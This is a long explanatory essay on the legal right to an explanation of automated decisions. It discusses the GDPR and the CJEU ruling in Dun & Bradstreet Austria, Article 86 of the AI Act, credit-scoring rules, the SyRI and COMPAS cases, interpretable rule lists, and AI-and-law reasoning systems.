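The less explanations help, the larger such a trial would need to be. Among the neurosurgeons, the maps produced a net gain of five correct decisions in 759. By the usual calculation, reliably detecting a difference that small in diagnoses would take more than 30,000 patients in each group. Detecting an effect on survival would take even more, since many corrected diagnoses would not change whether a patient lives. Spitzer and colleagues found a gain of seven percentage points for written reasoning compared with a single diagnosis. Detecting a gain of that size would take fewer than 1,000 patients in each group, if doctors differed little from one another.

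## The right to an explanation of an automated decision

A refused borrower may be owed reasons even if those reasons improve nobody's decisions, so a trial of whether explanations make patients healthier could not settle whether people are entitled to them. People in the European Union now have a legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, does not state this right clearly, and the EU's highest court confirmed it only in February 2025.

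### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

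Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71 does. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret EU law but do not themselves create duties.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, told machine learning researchers that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted this right in the binding text, but the final compromise left it only in the recital. They also noted that Articles 13 and 14, which mention "the logic involved", apply when an organisation obtains someone's data, usually before it has made a decision. On their reading, a bank could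 comply by describing in general terms how its scoring works, without telling an applicant why she received her score.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. The court later reasoned in much the same way.

It was also unclear who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could say that it only supplied scores and that the lender decided. The lender, in turn, could not explain a score it had not calculated. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

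The word "solely" still limits Article 22. If a loan officer weighs the score against other facts, the decision is probably not solely automated. But Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that people who have the final say may simply approve what the computer recommends, because they lack time, context or skill. An applicant usually can't tell whether the loan officer weighed the score or simply approved the recommendation.

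### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer, known as CK, whom a mobile phone company refused a contract of €10 a month. The company refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret.

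In 2019 an Austrian court ruled for CK. The agency had told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna decided the agency had already done enough to comply. She sued again, and the second court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her.

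The expert asked for the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

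The judges reasoned that, when a decision is automated, the main purpose of the information is to let the person use her rights under Article 22 to express her point of view and contest the decision. Those rights would not fully protect her if she could not first understand the reasons for the decision. From this and recital 71, the judges concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

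The explanation must therefore cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The company must still provide an explanation even if the procedure is complex. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017.

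The judges treated CK's right to check that her data were correct as a separate part of Article 15. They also held that the agency had to explain why the score it had sent her differed from the assessment behind the refusal.

| What the bank in the loan example might send | Would it probably be enough? |
|---|---|
| "We weigh your financial data equally" | No. This is much like what CK received |
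| The formula alone | Doubtful. It is much simpler than the formulas the judges had in mind, but the applicant would still need it in plain words |
| A letter about her rent, although the score decided the case | No. The bank did not actually apply that reason |
| The attributions −5, −4 and −3 | Doubtful, unless the bank also explains the comparison with the average applicant |
| The three inputs, her 52 points, the pass mark of 55, and the changes that would have brought approval | Yes |

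The last answer would be useful for contesting the refusal because it covers all three inputs. If the bank said only, and truthfully, that €300 more a month would have been enough, the applicant would not learn that her move had counted against her. The judgment doesn't specify how many counterfactuals a company must give, so a company could choose the one least likely to cause an argument.

The judges required explanations to give the principles actually applied, which made faithfulness a legal requirement. This is a problem for companies that explain a black box with approximate methods such as LIME or SHAP, because the judges did not consider how close an approximation has to be.

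### Trade secrets

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, when it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a country cannot exclude access in advance. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR's recitals, protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal to provide any information.

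The same procedure applies to information about other people, such as the comparison scores the expert wanted. CK may therefore be unable to verify the explanation herself, but an authority or court can do so for her. This protects her better than the company's word would, although it depends on an official having the time and expertise to examine the model.

The ruling also makes the conflict smaller than it looks. A bank can keep its formula from competitors and still tell an applicant which data it used and what would have changed the outcome, which is most of what she needs.

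### The AI Act's right, and when it begins

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the first provision in the binding text of the two laws to grant a right to an explanation of individual decisions. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

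Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act can also apply when a loan officer or recruiter makes the final choice. It covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education, law enforcement, the administration of justice and access to essential services, and it excludes the critical infrastructure systems on that list. Most AI medical devices are high-risk under a different annex, so a patient generally has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a diagnosis made with one. National or EU law can also create exceptions, and the article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right.

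The article also covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not necessarily how the model reached its output. An employer might comply by saying that software ranked the applicants by experience and test results, and that a manager interviewed the top ten. Courts have not yet decided whether a rejected applicant is also entitled to know why the software ranked her below the top ten.

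The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk systems but not the right to an explanation. It delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The right is in Article 86, which is part of Chapter IX and is not on the list of delayed provisions. It therefore keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which the amendment left unchanged, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms.

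In practice, however, the amendment probably delays the right for most people, because it also rewrote Article 111, which exempts older systems. Under the new wording, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. Operators include organisations that use a system.

For the uses in Annex III, the Chapter III date is now 2 December 2027, and every system in use today is older than that. Suppose an employer bought newly released recruitment software in September 2026. Under the exemption's original cut-off of 2 August 2026, a rejected applicant could have relied on Article 86 immediately. Under the amended wording, she cannot unless the software's design changes significantly after the new date. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems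 stay the same.

A court could read the exemption more narrowly. The amendment's recitals present it as a way to give manufacturers time and spare them new certificates, and an employer can explain a decision without redesigning anything. But the article exempts operators from the whole Act, except its bans on certain practices. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are also postponed, which is another argument for delay.

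Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for delaying the Act without fixing it, and argues that the Act regulates too much. People who hoped to use Article 86 have the opposite complaint, because an exemption designed for manufacturers may also suspend their right to an explanation.

### Explanations of credit decisions

For loans, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive is more specific and matters more. Countries had to apply it from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 lets the consumer ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also express her point of view and ask for a review.

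The rule requires only that automated processing be "involved", so the bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring because the directive already provides the right to an explanation. This matters little to the loan applicant if the directive gives her at least as much as Article 86 would.

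The directive also requires banks to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The applicant could object that moving house is not a financial circumstance, but only if the explanation shows that the move affected the decision. The bank might reply that people who have moved recently default more often, and a court would have to decide whether that makes the information relevant.

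### When a public body could not explain its system

Courts have also ruled against opaque systems without relying on a right to an explanation. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because people who knew them could adapt their behaviour. It also did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them.

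The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked, and people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report they knew nothing about. Municipalities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, and the judges could not rule out that it discriminated against the people living there.

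Teachers in Houston, Texas, won a similar argument under the US Constitution, which forbids public bodies to take away certain interests, including some jobs, without a fair procedure. Their school district rated them partly on how much their pupils' test results had improved, using a score calculated by a private company, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The company kept its formula and software secret, so teachers could not check their scores. The district had also told them that it could not correct one teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

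In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim about unfair procedure go to trial but rejected their other claims. He wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy, and he did not think the company had to reveal its secrets. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

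The Houston teachers needed something different from what CK needed. To check whether a score was calculated correctly, a teacher needs the data, the formula, however complex, and an expert who can repeat the calculation. A short counterfactual would not reveal an arithmetical mistake, because the company would generate the counterfactual with the same faulty program. The judgment in CK's case makes explanations easier to understand, but it is less help to someone who wants to recalculate the result.

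In both the Dutch and the American case, the people affected benefited because a public body stopped using a system or stopped using it in a particular way. Most of them never received an explanation. These changes protected people who would not have known to ask for one, whereas the GDPR's right helps only those who ask.

### Whether people are owed an explanation

Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that there is a good moral reason for a legal right to an explanation. She starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent and pursue their own interests within institutions that have power over them. People need to know the rules such an institution applies to them so that they can plan around them and object if it applies them wrongly.

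The argument has three main premises. People have a strong interest in self-advocacy, especially towards institutions they can't realistically avoid, such as employers and courts. To advocate for themselves, they need explanations of both the rules behind a decision and why those rules are justified. And this interest is important enough to outweigh the burden of providing explanations. If all three are true, institutions have a duty to explain, whether a computer or an official makes the decision.

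The loan applicant illustrates the second premise, because she can decide to delay her next move, or tell the bank about her new job, only if she knows that recent moves count. But the premise is less convincing where someone else can protect her interests better. A regulator who examines 10,000 refusals may find discrimination that no single applicant could detect from her own explanation.

The burden in the third premise also varies. A bank that uses a simple formula can explain a refusal with little effort. A hospital that gave up a much more accurate black-box model to explain its diagnoses would harm patients. A tax authority that published its fraud indicators would help people evade detection. Vredenburgh's argument is therefore strongest where rules are simple to state and people can honestly change what they do.

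In *No Right to an Explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that in most cases there is no such right. They distinguish several things people might mean by it and argue that the most plausible versions are superfluous, impossible to obtain or based on the wrong grounds.

An applicant may need an explanation to use her other rights. She can demand a correction if the bank wrongly recorded a missed payment, and she can sue if it discriminated against her, but she has to discover the wrong first. The right to an explanation is not superfluous just because the wrong lies in the false record or the discrimination rather than in the missing explanation. Defendants likewise need a lawyer mainly to protect their other rights, and few people conclude that the right to a lawyer is superfluous.

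Nobody can give a complete account of a neural network that a person could understand, which is a strong objection to a right to know everything that caused an output. It is a weaker objection to the explanation the Court of Justice requires, because a bank can say which data it used and test what would have changed the result. If the bank chose a black box when an interpretable model would have done as well, it also can't fairly use the model's opacity as an excuse.

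A right is poorly justified if the reason given for it supports a different right instead. If the reason is that the bank owes the applicant respect, a fair hearing might respect her more than a list of inputs would. If the aim is fair lending, demanding audits might achieve more. This objection succeeds against the view that an explanation is valuable regardless of what the person can do with it. Vredenburgh's argument rests on what people can do once they know the rules, so the objection defeats it only if they could do as much without an explanation.

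Karlan and Kugelberg's argument therefore leaves room for a limited right. A person could have a claim to the information she needs to act or object, if the institution can provide it and no other protection would serve her as well.

### Justification instead of a technical explanation

Górski agrees that people are owed something but thinks that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give them. When a bank gives customers output designed for developers, Górski calls the explanations a "regulatory fiction", because the bank complies with the law on paper while the customers learn nothing they can use. In earlier experiments, Górski and Ramakrishna showed lawyers passages of text in which LIME, SHAP and a similar method had marked the most influential parts. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret the markings because they are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

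Górski instead proposes a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. The model is a court, where judges are not expected to describe the brain activity behind their rulings. A Polish court that consults an expert must still give its own reasons, and cannot simply answer that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that uses a credit score should likewise have to give its own reasons.

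This is a good description of what the applicant needs to judge whether the refusal was lawful. Knowing that the move lowered her score by five points does not tell her whether the bank was allowed to consider it. To justify the decision, the bank would have to defend considering the move, and she could challenge its reasons.

But a justification can hide the real reason, as the employee's letter about the applicant's rent might. If she shows that the employee has her rent wrong, her score will still be 52. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, supported by logical rules about common credit cases. This would make it even easier to produce convincing reasons that played no part in the decision.

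The requirement to explain the principles actually applied guards against this. Giving both an explanation and a justification is therefore better than giving a justification alone. The bank would tell the applicant that the move lowered her score by five points, and then explain why the law allows the bank to count it.

### Whether explanations help people to contest decisions

The legal right assumes that people who understand a decision are better able to contest it. Most experiments have instead measured whether explanations make decisions seem fair. *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (Reuben Binns and colleagues, 2018) reports three such experiments. Participants read about automated decisions, such as a refused loan, with one of four kinds of explanation: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, a similar past case, or figures about groups of people like the person affected.

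The kind of explanation affected participants' sense of fairness mainly when they saw several kinds and could compare them. When each participant saw only one kind, differences between the decisions themselves obscured any effect of the explanation. Real applicants usually get a single explanation, so the kind they get might affect their sense of fairness less than a designer who has compared several would expect.

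In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied the separate effects of explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision on 267 people who considered loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both perceptions contributed to how fair the decision seemed overall. Human oversight had no detectable effect. This supports giving people both an explanation and an appeal, as the GDPR and the credit directive do, because each seems to address a different concern.

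A decision can seem fair without being fair, though. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), by Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues, tested this with an AI that guessed people's occupations from short biographies and explained each guess by highlighting the words that had influenced it. When the words were irrelevant to the job and clearly linked to gender, participants overruled more of the guesses that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants accepted more of the stereotyped mistakes. The explanations did not help them tell right guesses from wrong ones.

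People seem to react to whether the reasons in an explanation look acceptable, which helps them find improper reasons but not wrong facts. A loan applicant whose explanation mentions income and missed payments may think it sounds reasonable and decide not to complain, even if the bank has recorded the wrong income. If the explanation mentioned her postcode, she might complain even if the refusal was correct.

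None of these three studies measured whether people with an explanation were more likely to win an appeal. Researchers could test this by giving participants a refusal based on a file with a planted error, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed. They could vary the explanation and count how many participants found the error and based their objection on it. Another group could receive only their recorded data, because checking the record might reveal the error just as well as an explanation of the model.

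## Reasons and algorithms in court

Anyone who contests a decision far enough ends up before a judge, who must also give reasons. From those reasons, the parties can see that the ruling has a basis in law, a higher court can check it, and people in similar situations can learn what to expect. Suppose the loan applicant sues the bank for counting her move against her, and loses. If the judge wrote only "claim dismissed", her lawyer could not tell whether the judge thought the move had made no difference or thought the law allowed the bank to consider it. Appeal courts usually leave findings of fact alone but decide questions of law afresh, so the lawyer needs to know which it was before advising her whether to appeal. Other borrowers would not learn whether a bank may count a move against them.

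An appeal court may overturn a criminal sentence if the judge gave no reasons for it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court repeated an older rule that judges misuse their discretion if they impose a sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process". Porębski, in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, considers it more important that reasons allow other courts to review a decision than that they inform the parties.

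### What caused a ruling and what justifies it

A judge's reasons justify a decision, but they may leave out what swayed the judge. *Explainable AI and Law* (Richmond, Muddamsetty and colleagues, 2023) compared the duty to give reasons in Germany, France, Denmark, the UK, EU law and European human rights law. The details differed, but none of these systems required a complete account of what caused a decision.

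Judges' written reasons can omit what influenced their decisions, as a 2016 experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn shows. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant, and which outcome an earlier ruling supported. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by about 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the earlier ruling had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

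An accurate account of what caused a model's output would not satisfy a court either. Suppose a court used a model to decide whether to jail a defendant until his trial, and could prove that the model rated him as high-risk because he was 19 and male. His lawyer would still ask what law allows a judge to jail someone for his age and sex, but would not have known to ask this without the account.

Whether a sound justification written afterwards is enough depends on who writes it and whether that person can still change the decision. A judge who leans towards one side but finds that the argument for it fails can decide the other way. The judge must also follow the stated reasons in the next similar case, or explain why not. An official who adds legal reasons to a computer's decision but cannot change it does neither. Her argument may be correct, but she would have looked for an equally good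 one if the computer had decided the opposite.

### Eric Loomis and the secret score

The best-known court case about an opaque risk score began with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's COMPAS scores. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three scales, which cover the period before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed a total of six years in prison and five years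 of supervision.

Loomis argued that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he could not check the scores because Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, kept the calculation secret. He also objected that COMPAS assessed him by the behaviour of a group and took his sex into account.

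In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers in it, such as his 12 previous arrests. He could also present other evidence that the scores were wrong. If the loan applicant could likewise check her recorded income and payments but not the formula, she could correct a false entry but not object to the five points for moving.

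The secrecy also affected the argument about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared men only with other men. The court did not decide who was right, but held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate.

The ruling did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report that includes COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

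- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- Northpointe developed it to help prison and probation staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

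These warnings are accurate, but a judge can do little with them, because knowing that the scores may be too high for minority offenders doesn't show whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

The requirement of independent reasons has a similar weakness. It ensures that a sentence is defensible without the score, but it can't show whether the score made the sentence longer. The judge in Loomis's case later said that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same". That may be true, but he was defending his own decision. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment did not write down what had influenced them. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack said that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, but nobody can tell from a transcript which of the two a judge did.

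Another justice, Shirley Abrahamson, agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and had received few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe. Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. Such a discussion would be more useful than a standard warning, although judges would need to know more about COMPAS than Northpointe had disclosed.

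### Three rules that predict about as well

The secrecy would be easier to defend if COMPAS predicted much better than a method anyone could read. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested this on 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014. Rudin was one of the researchers. Their program searches for the list of if-then rules that best balances accuracy and brevity, and proves that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data. One of its lists predicts whether someone will face a new charge within two years:

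1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Rule lists of this kind were right about 66.5% of the time for people whose data had not been used to build them, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Because 46% of the people faced a new charge, predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid also found, with data from the same county, that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

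The comparison is somewhat uneven. The program learned from Broward County records, which probably gave it an advantage over a national tool, and it gives a yes or no, while COMPAS gives a score from one to ten. But the result still makes it hard to argue that courts need the secret model for its accuracy.

A more serious objection is that a readable rule can still be a bad one. The list is wrong about one person in three. When the researchers let the program use race, its best lists ignored it, but their error rates still differed between racial groups about as much as those of COMPAS. The first rule also classes every man under 21 as a likely reoffender, even if he has no record. Angelino and colleagues themselves warn that such lists are unsuitable for making policy, because the lists do not show what causes reoffending or weigh the harm of wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend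 against the harm of wrongly predicting that they won't.

A similar rule would probably also have predicted that Loomis, who had 12 previous arrests, would reoffend. Loomis would have learned little about himself from it, but it could have helped his judge, who thought that the scores "reinforced" his view of Loomis's record. According to Northpointe's own guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, so the judge may have counted the same record twice. If he had been able to read the rule, he could hardly have mistaken its prediction for evidence independent of that record.

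### Reasons from rules, cases and arguments

Neither COMPAS nor the rule list gives a legal reason. Researchers in the field of AI and law have tried to generate such reasons since the 1970s. *Explanation in AI and law* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bollegala, 2020) describes explanation as central to the field's systems from the start.

The simplest programs apply written rules, as TAXMAN did for corporate tax law in 1976. In the loan applicant's case, such a program might start from the rule that banks may assess people only on their financial circumstances, add that moving house is not a financial circumstance, and conclude that the bank may not count her move. These steps are both a faithful explanation of the program's answer and a legal justification for it. But the bank would dispute the second step, which someone had to put into the program.

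When rules leave a question open, lawyers compare the case with earlier ones. HYPO, a program from 1989, did this for trade secret cases. Suppose a bakery sues a former employee for using its recipe. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, but the bakery had shown the recipe to outsiders. A program like HYPO would look for a similar case that an employer won and cite it for the bakery. It would then argue for the employee that the earlier case was different because that employer had shown its secret to nobody. According to Sartor and Bench-Capon, HYPO and its successor CATO produced arguments for both sides but did not attempt to decide between them.

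To reach a decision, a program needs a way to determine which facts outweigh others. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes how to derive this from an earlier case by turning the case into three rules: one that favours the plaintiff, one that favours the defendant, and one that gives either of the first two priority over the other. If an employer with a confidentiality agreement once won despite having shown its secret to outsiders, the third rule gives the agreement more weight than the disclosure. The program can then apply that rule to the bakery.

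A third approach, based on work by Phan Minh Dung in 1995, represents a dispute as arguments that attack one another. In the simplest version, an argument stands if every argument attacking it has been defeated. The bakery argues that the employee broke his agreement. He replies that the recipe was no longer secret, and the bakery answers that the outsiders had also promised to keep it secret. Nothing attacks this answer, so it stands and defeats his reply, and the bakery wins. If the employee can prove that the outsiders made no such promise, his reply stands again and he wins. Unlike a risk score or a list of attributions, an explanation in this form shows the losing party which argument to attack.

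Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, built such a model for the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights and tested how effective and usable the resulting tools were. The difficulty with all three approaches is that people usually have to turn the case documents into facts the program can use. This step involves much of the judgement in a case, such as deciding whether a vague remark was a promise of secrecy.

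Machine learning avoids this work by learning from the text of past cases, but it loses the legal reasons. In 2016 researchers trained a program to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and the only explanations for its predictions were lists of 20 words ordered by weight. A party could not base an appeal on such a list. *Explainable NLLP*, by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, reviewed 40 papers on explaining programs that process legal text and found that the papers generally did not discuss what the explanations were for.

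A newer idea is to combine language models with rules taken from legislation and legal practice. The University of Bergen's *LEXplain explained* describes a project to do this while an official keeps control of the decision. For instance, a language model could suggest that a remark was a promise, and a rule-based program could work out what follows legally. The official would have to check the suggestion against the documents, because the language model would still be a black box.

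### Matching the system to the court

Richmond and colleagues reviewed 137 articles and concluded that different areas of law need different systems, because people reason differently in them.

| Kind of reasoning | What the system does | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | deduces an answer from if-then rules | narrow fields with settled rules |
| Arguments | compares arguments for and against | conflicting or uncertain information |
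| Cases | looks for similar earlier cases | fields with many precedents, or decisions on whether to believe someone |
| Evidence | compares scenarios, probabilities or chains of inference | disputed facts; probabilities suit forensic evidence |
| Hybrid | combines several of these | cases that raise several kinds of question |

Richmond and colleagues find that post-hoc explanations of neural networks are only technical and do not yet meet the needs of the law. Their classification is a sensible guide for developers, but it is based on what researchers have proposed rather than what has worked in courts. By their own summary, well over half of the works they list contain no evaluation.

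Porębski bases the choice on what is at stake. He would ban unexplained black boxes from all courts, because the parties need to know the grounds for a decision. In civil cases, such as contract disputes, he would be more flexible about black boxes with post-hoc explanations, since speed matters more and the loser usually only has to pay money. In criminal cases, he would allow only interpretable models, because the defendant can be imprisoned and an approximate explanation could create a doubt that leads to an acquittal, since courts must resolve remaining doubts in the defendant's favour. Poland already makes a similar distinction for online hearings, which it has broadly allowed in civil cases since 2020 but restricts in criminal ones.

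The argument from doubt is strongest for evidence of guilt. Loomis had already pleaded guilty, and in Wisconsin the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The argument from imprisonment does apply to him, and by Porębski's standard COMPAS would have been unacceptable. The line between criminal and civil law is less convincing, because some civil cases are about more than money. A parent who may lose custody of a child has at least as much reason to demand an interpretable model as someone facing a small fine.

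### How people use scores and drafts

Few studies have tested whether an explanation would change what judges do with a risk score. The closest experiments used members of the public. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to estimate how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested before it. Some also saw a computer's estimate, and in one version they learned which facts had made it notably high or low. People could not reliably judge the accuracy of the computer's estimates or their own in any version.

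In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court received risk scores for randomly chosen real cases before deciding whether to demand cash bail, a deposit that defendants must pay to go free until trial. Kosuke Imai and his colleagues found that the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of these decisions. The formula behind the scores is public, unlike that of COMPAS, so secrecy cannot be the whole reason that risk scores help judges so little. However, the experiment compared decisions made with and without the score, and did not test whether explaining the score would help.

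Resck and colleagues cite two studies of AI-written legal summaries that highlighted the passages the model had focused on. In one, the highlights helped people review the summaries faster, and people trusted and preferred the highlighted versions. In the other, the highlights did not change how much time readers spent on different parts, although they may have affected where readers looked and when. Faster review is useful if the summary is right, but more trust is a drawback if the summary has left out something important.

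### Evidence from machines

AI output is also used as evidence in court. For example, a party might offer a program's estimate of a car's speed without calling an expert. The other side can't cross-examine a program, and the US rules on expert testimony were written for human witnesses. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would have filled this gap by holding such output to the standard for expert testimony. The party offering it would have had to show that it was based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule would not have required an explanation as such, but it is hard to show that a program applied its method reliably in a particular case if nobody can follow what it did.

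According to the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the committee that drafts these rules voted eight to one to publish the proposal for comment, without presuming that it should become law. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant, and Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, found it too broad.

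The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the text in its May report but did not recommend adopting it, and in June the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version would need more than three years to take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, judges have to apply the existing rules of evidence to AI output.

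### Language models and judges

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if courts use it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are exempt. The Act's recitals say that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. The EU has postponed the detailed duties for such systems.

In October 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that members of their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help prepare rulings that contained serious errors. Both judges had withdrawn the rulings after lawyers pointed out the mistakes. The lawyers could find them only because the courts had given written reasons, with quotations and facts that could be checked against the record.

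A language model may also be swayed by different things than a judge. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war crimes appeal from Spamann and Klöhn's experiment. It followed the precedent and was not affected by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, the opposite of what the human judges did. One case and one older model can't show how language models would judge in general, and a good judge sometimes has reason to depart from a weak precedent. But the result weakens the assumption that a human's decision always follows the legal reasons given for it more closely than a model's does.

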